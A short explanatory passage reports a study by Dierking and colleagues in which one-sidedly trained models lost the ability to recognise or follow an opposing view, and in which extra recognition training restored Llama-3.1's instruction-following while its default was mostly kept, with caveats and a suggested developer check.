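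In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the other view. Dierking and colleagues gave one model, Llama-3.1, a little extra training on recognising both sides. Its success at following either instruction rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained default. Some of that gain may come from similar wording in the recognition questions and the instructions. The original training was also deliberately one-sided and used multiple-choice questions, so professional models trained on mixed feedback may lose less. A developer can check this by regularly asking for the minority style during training and having experts who use it judge the results.
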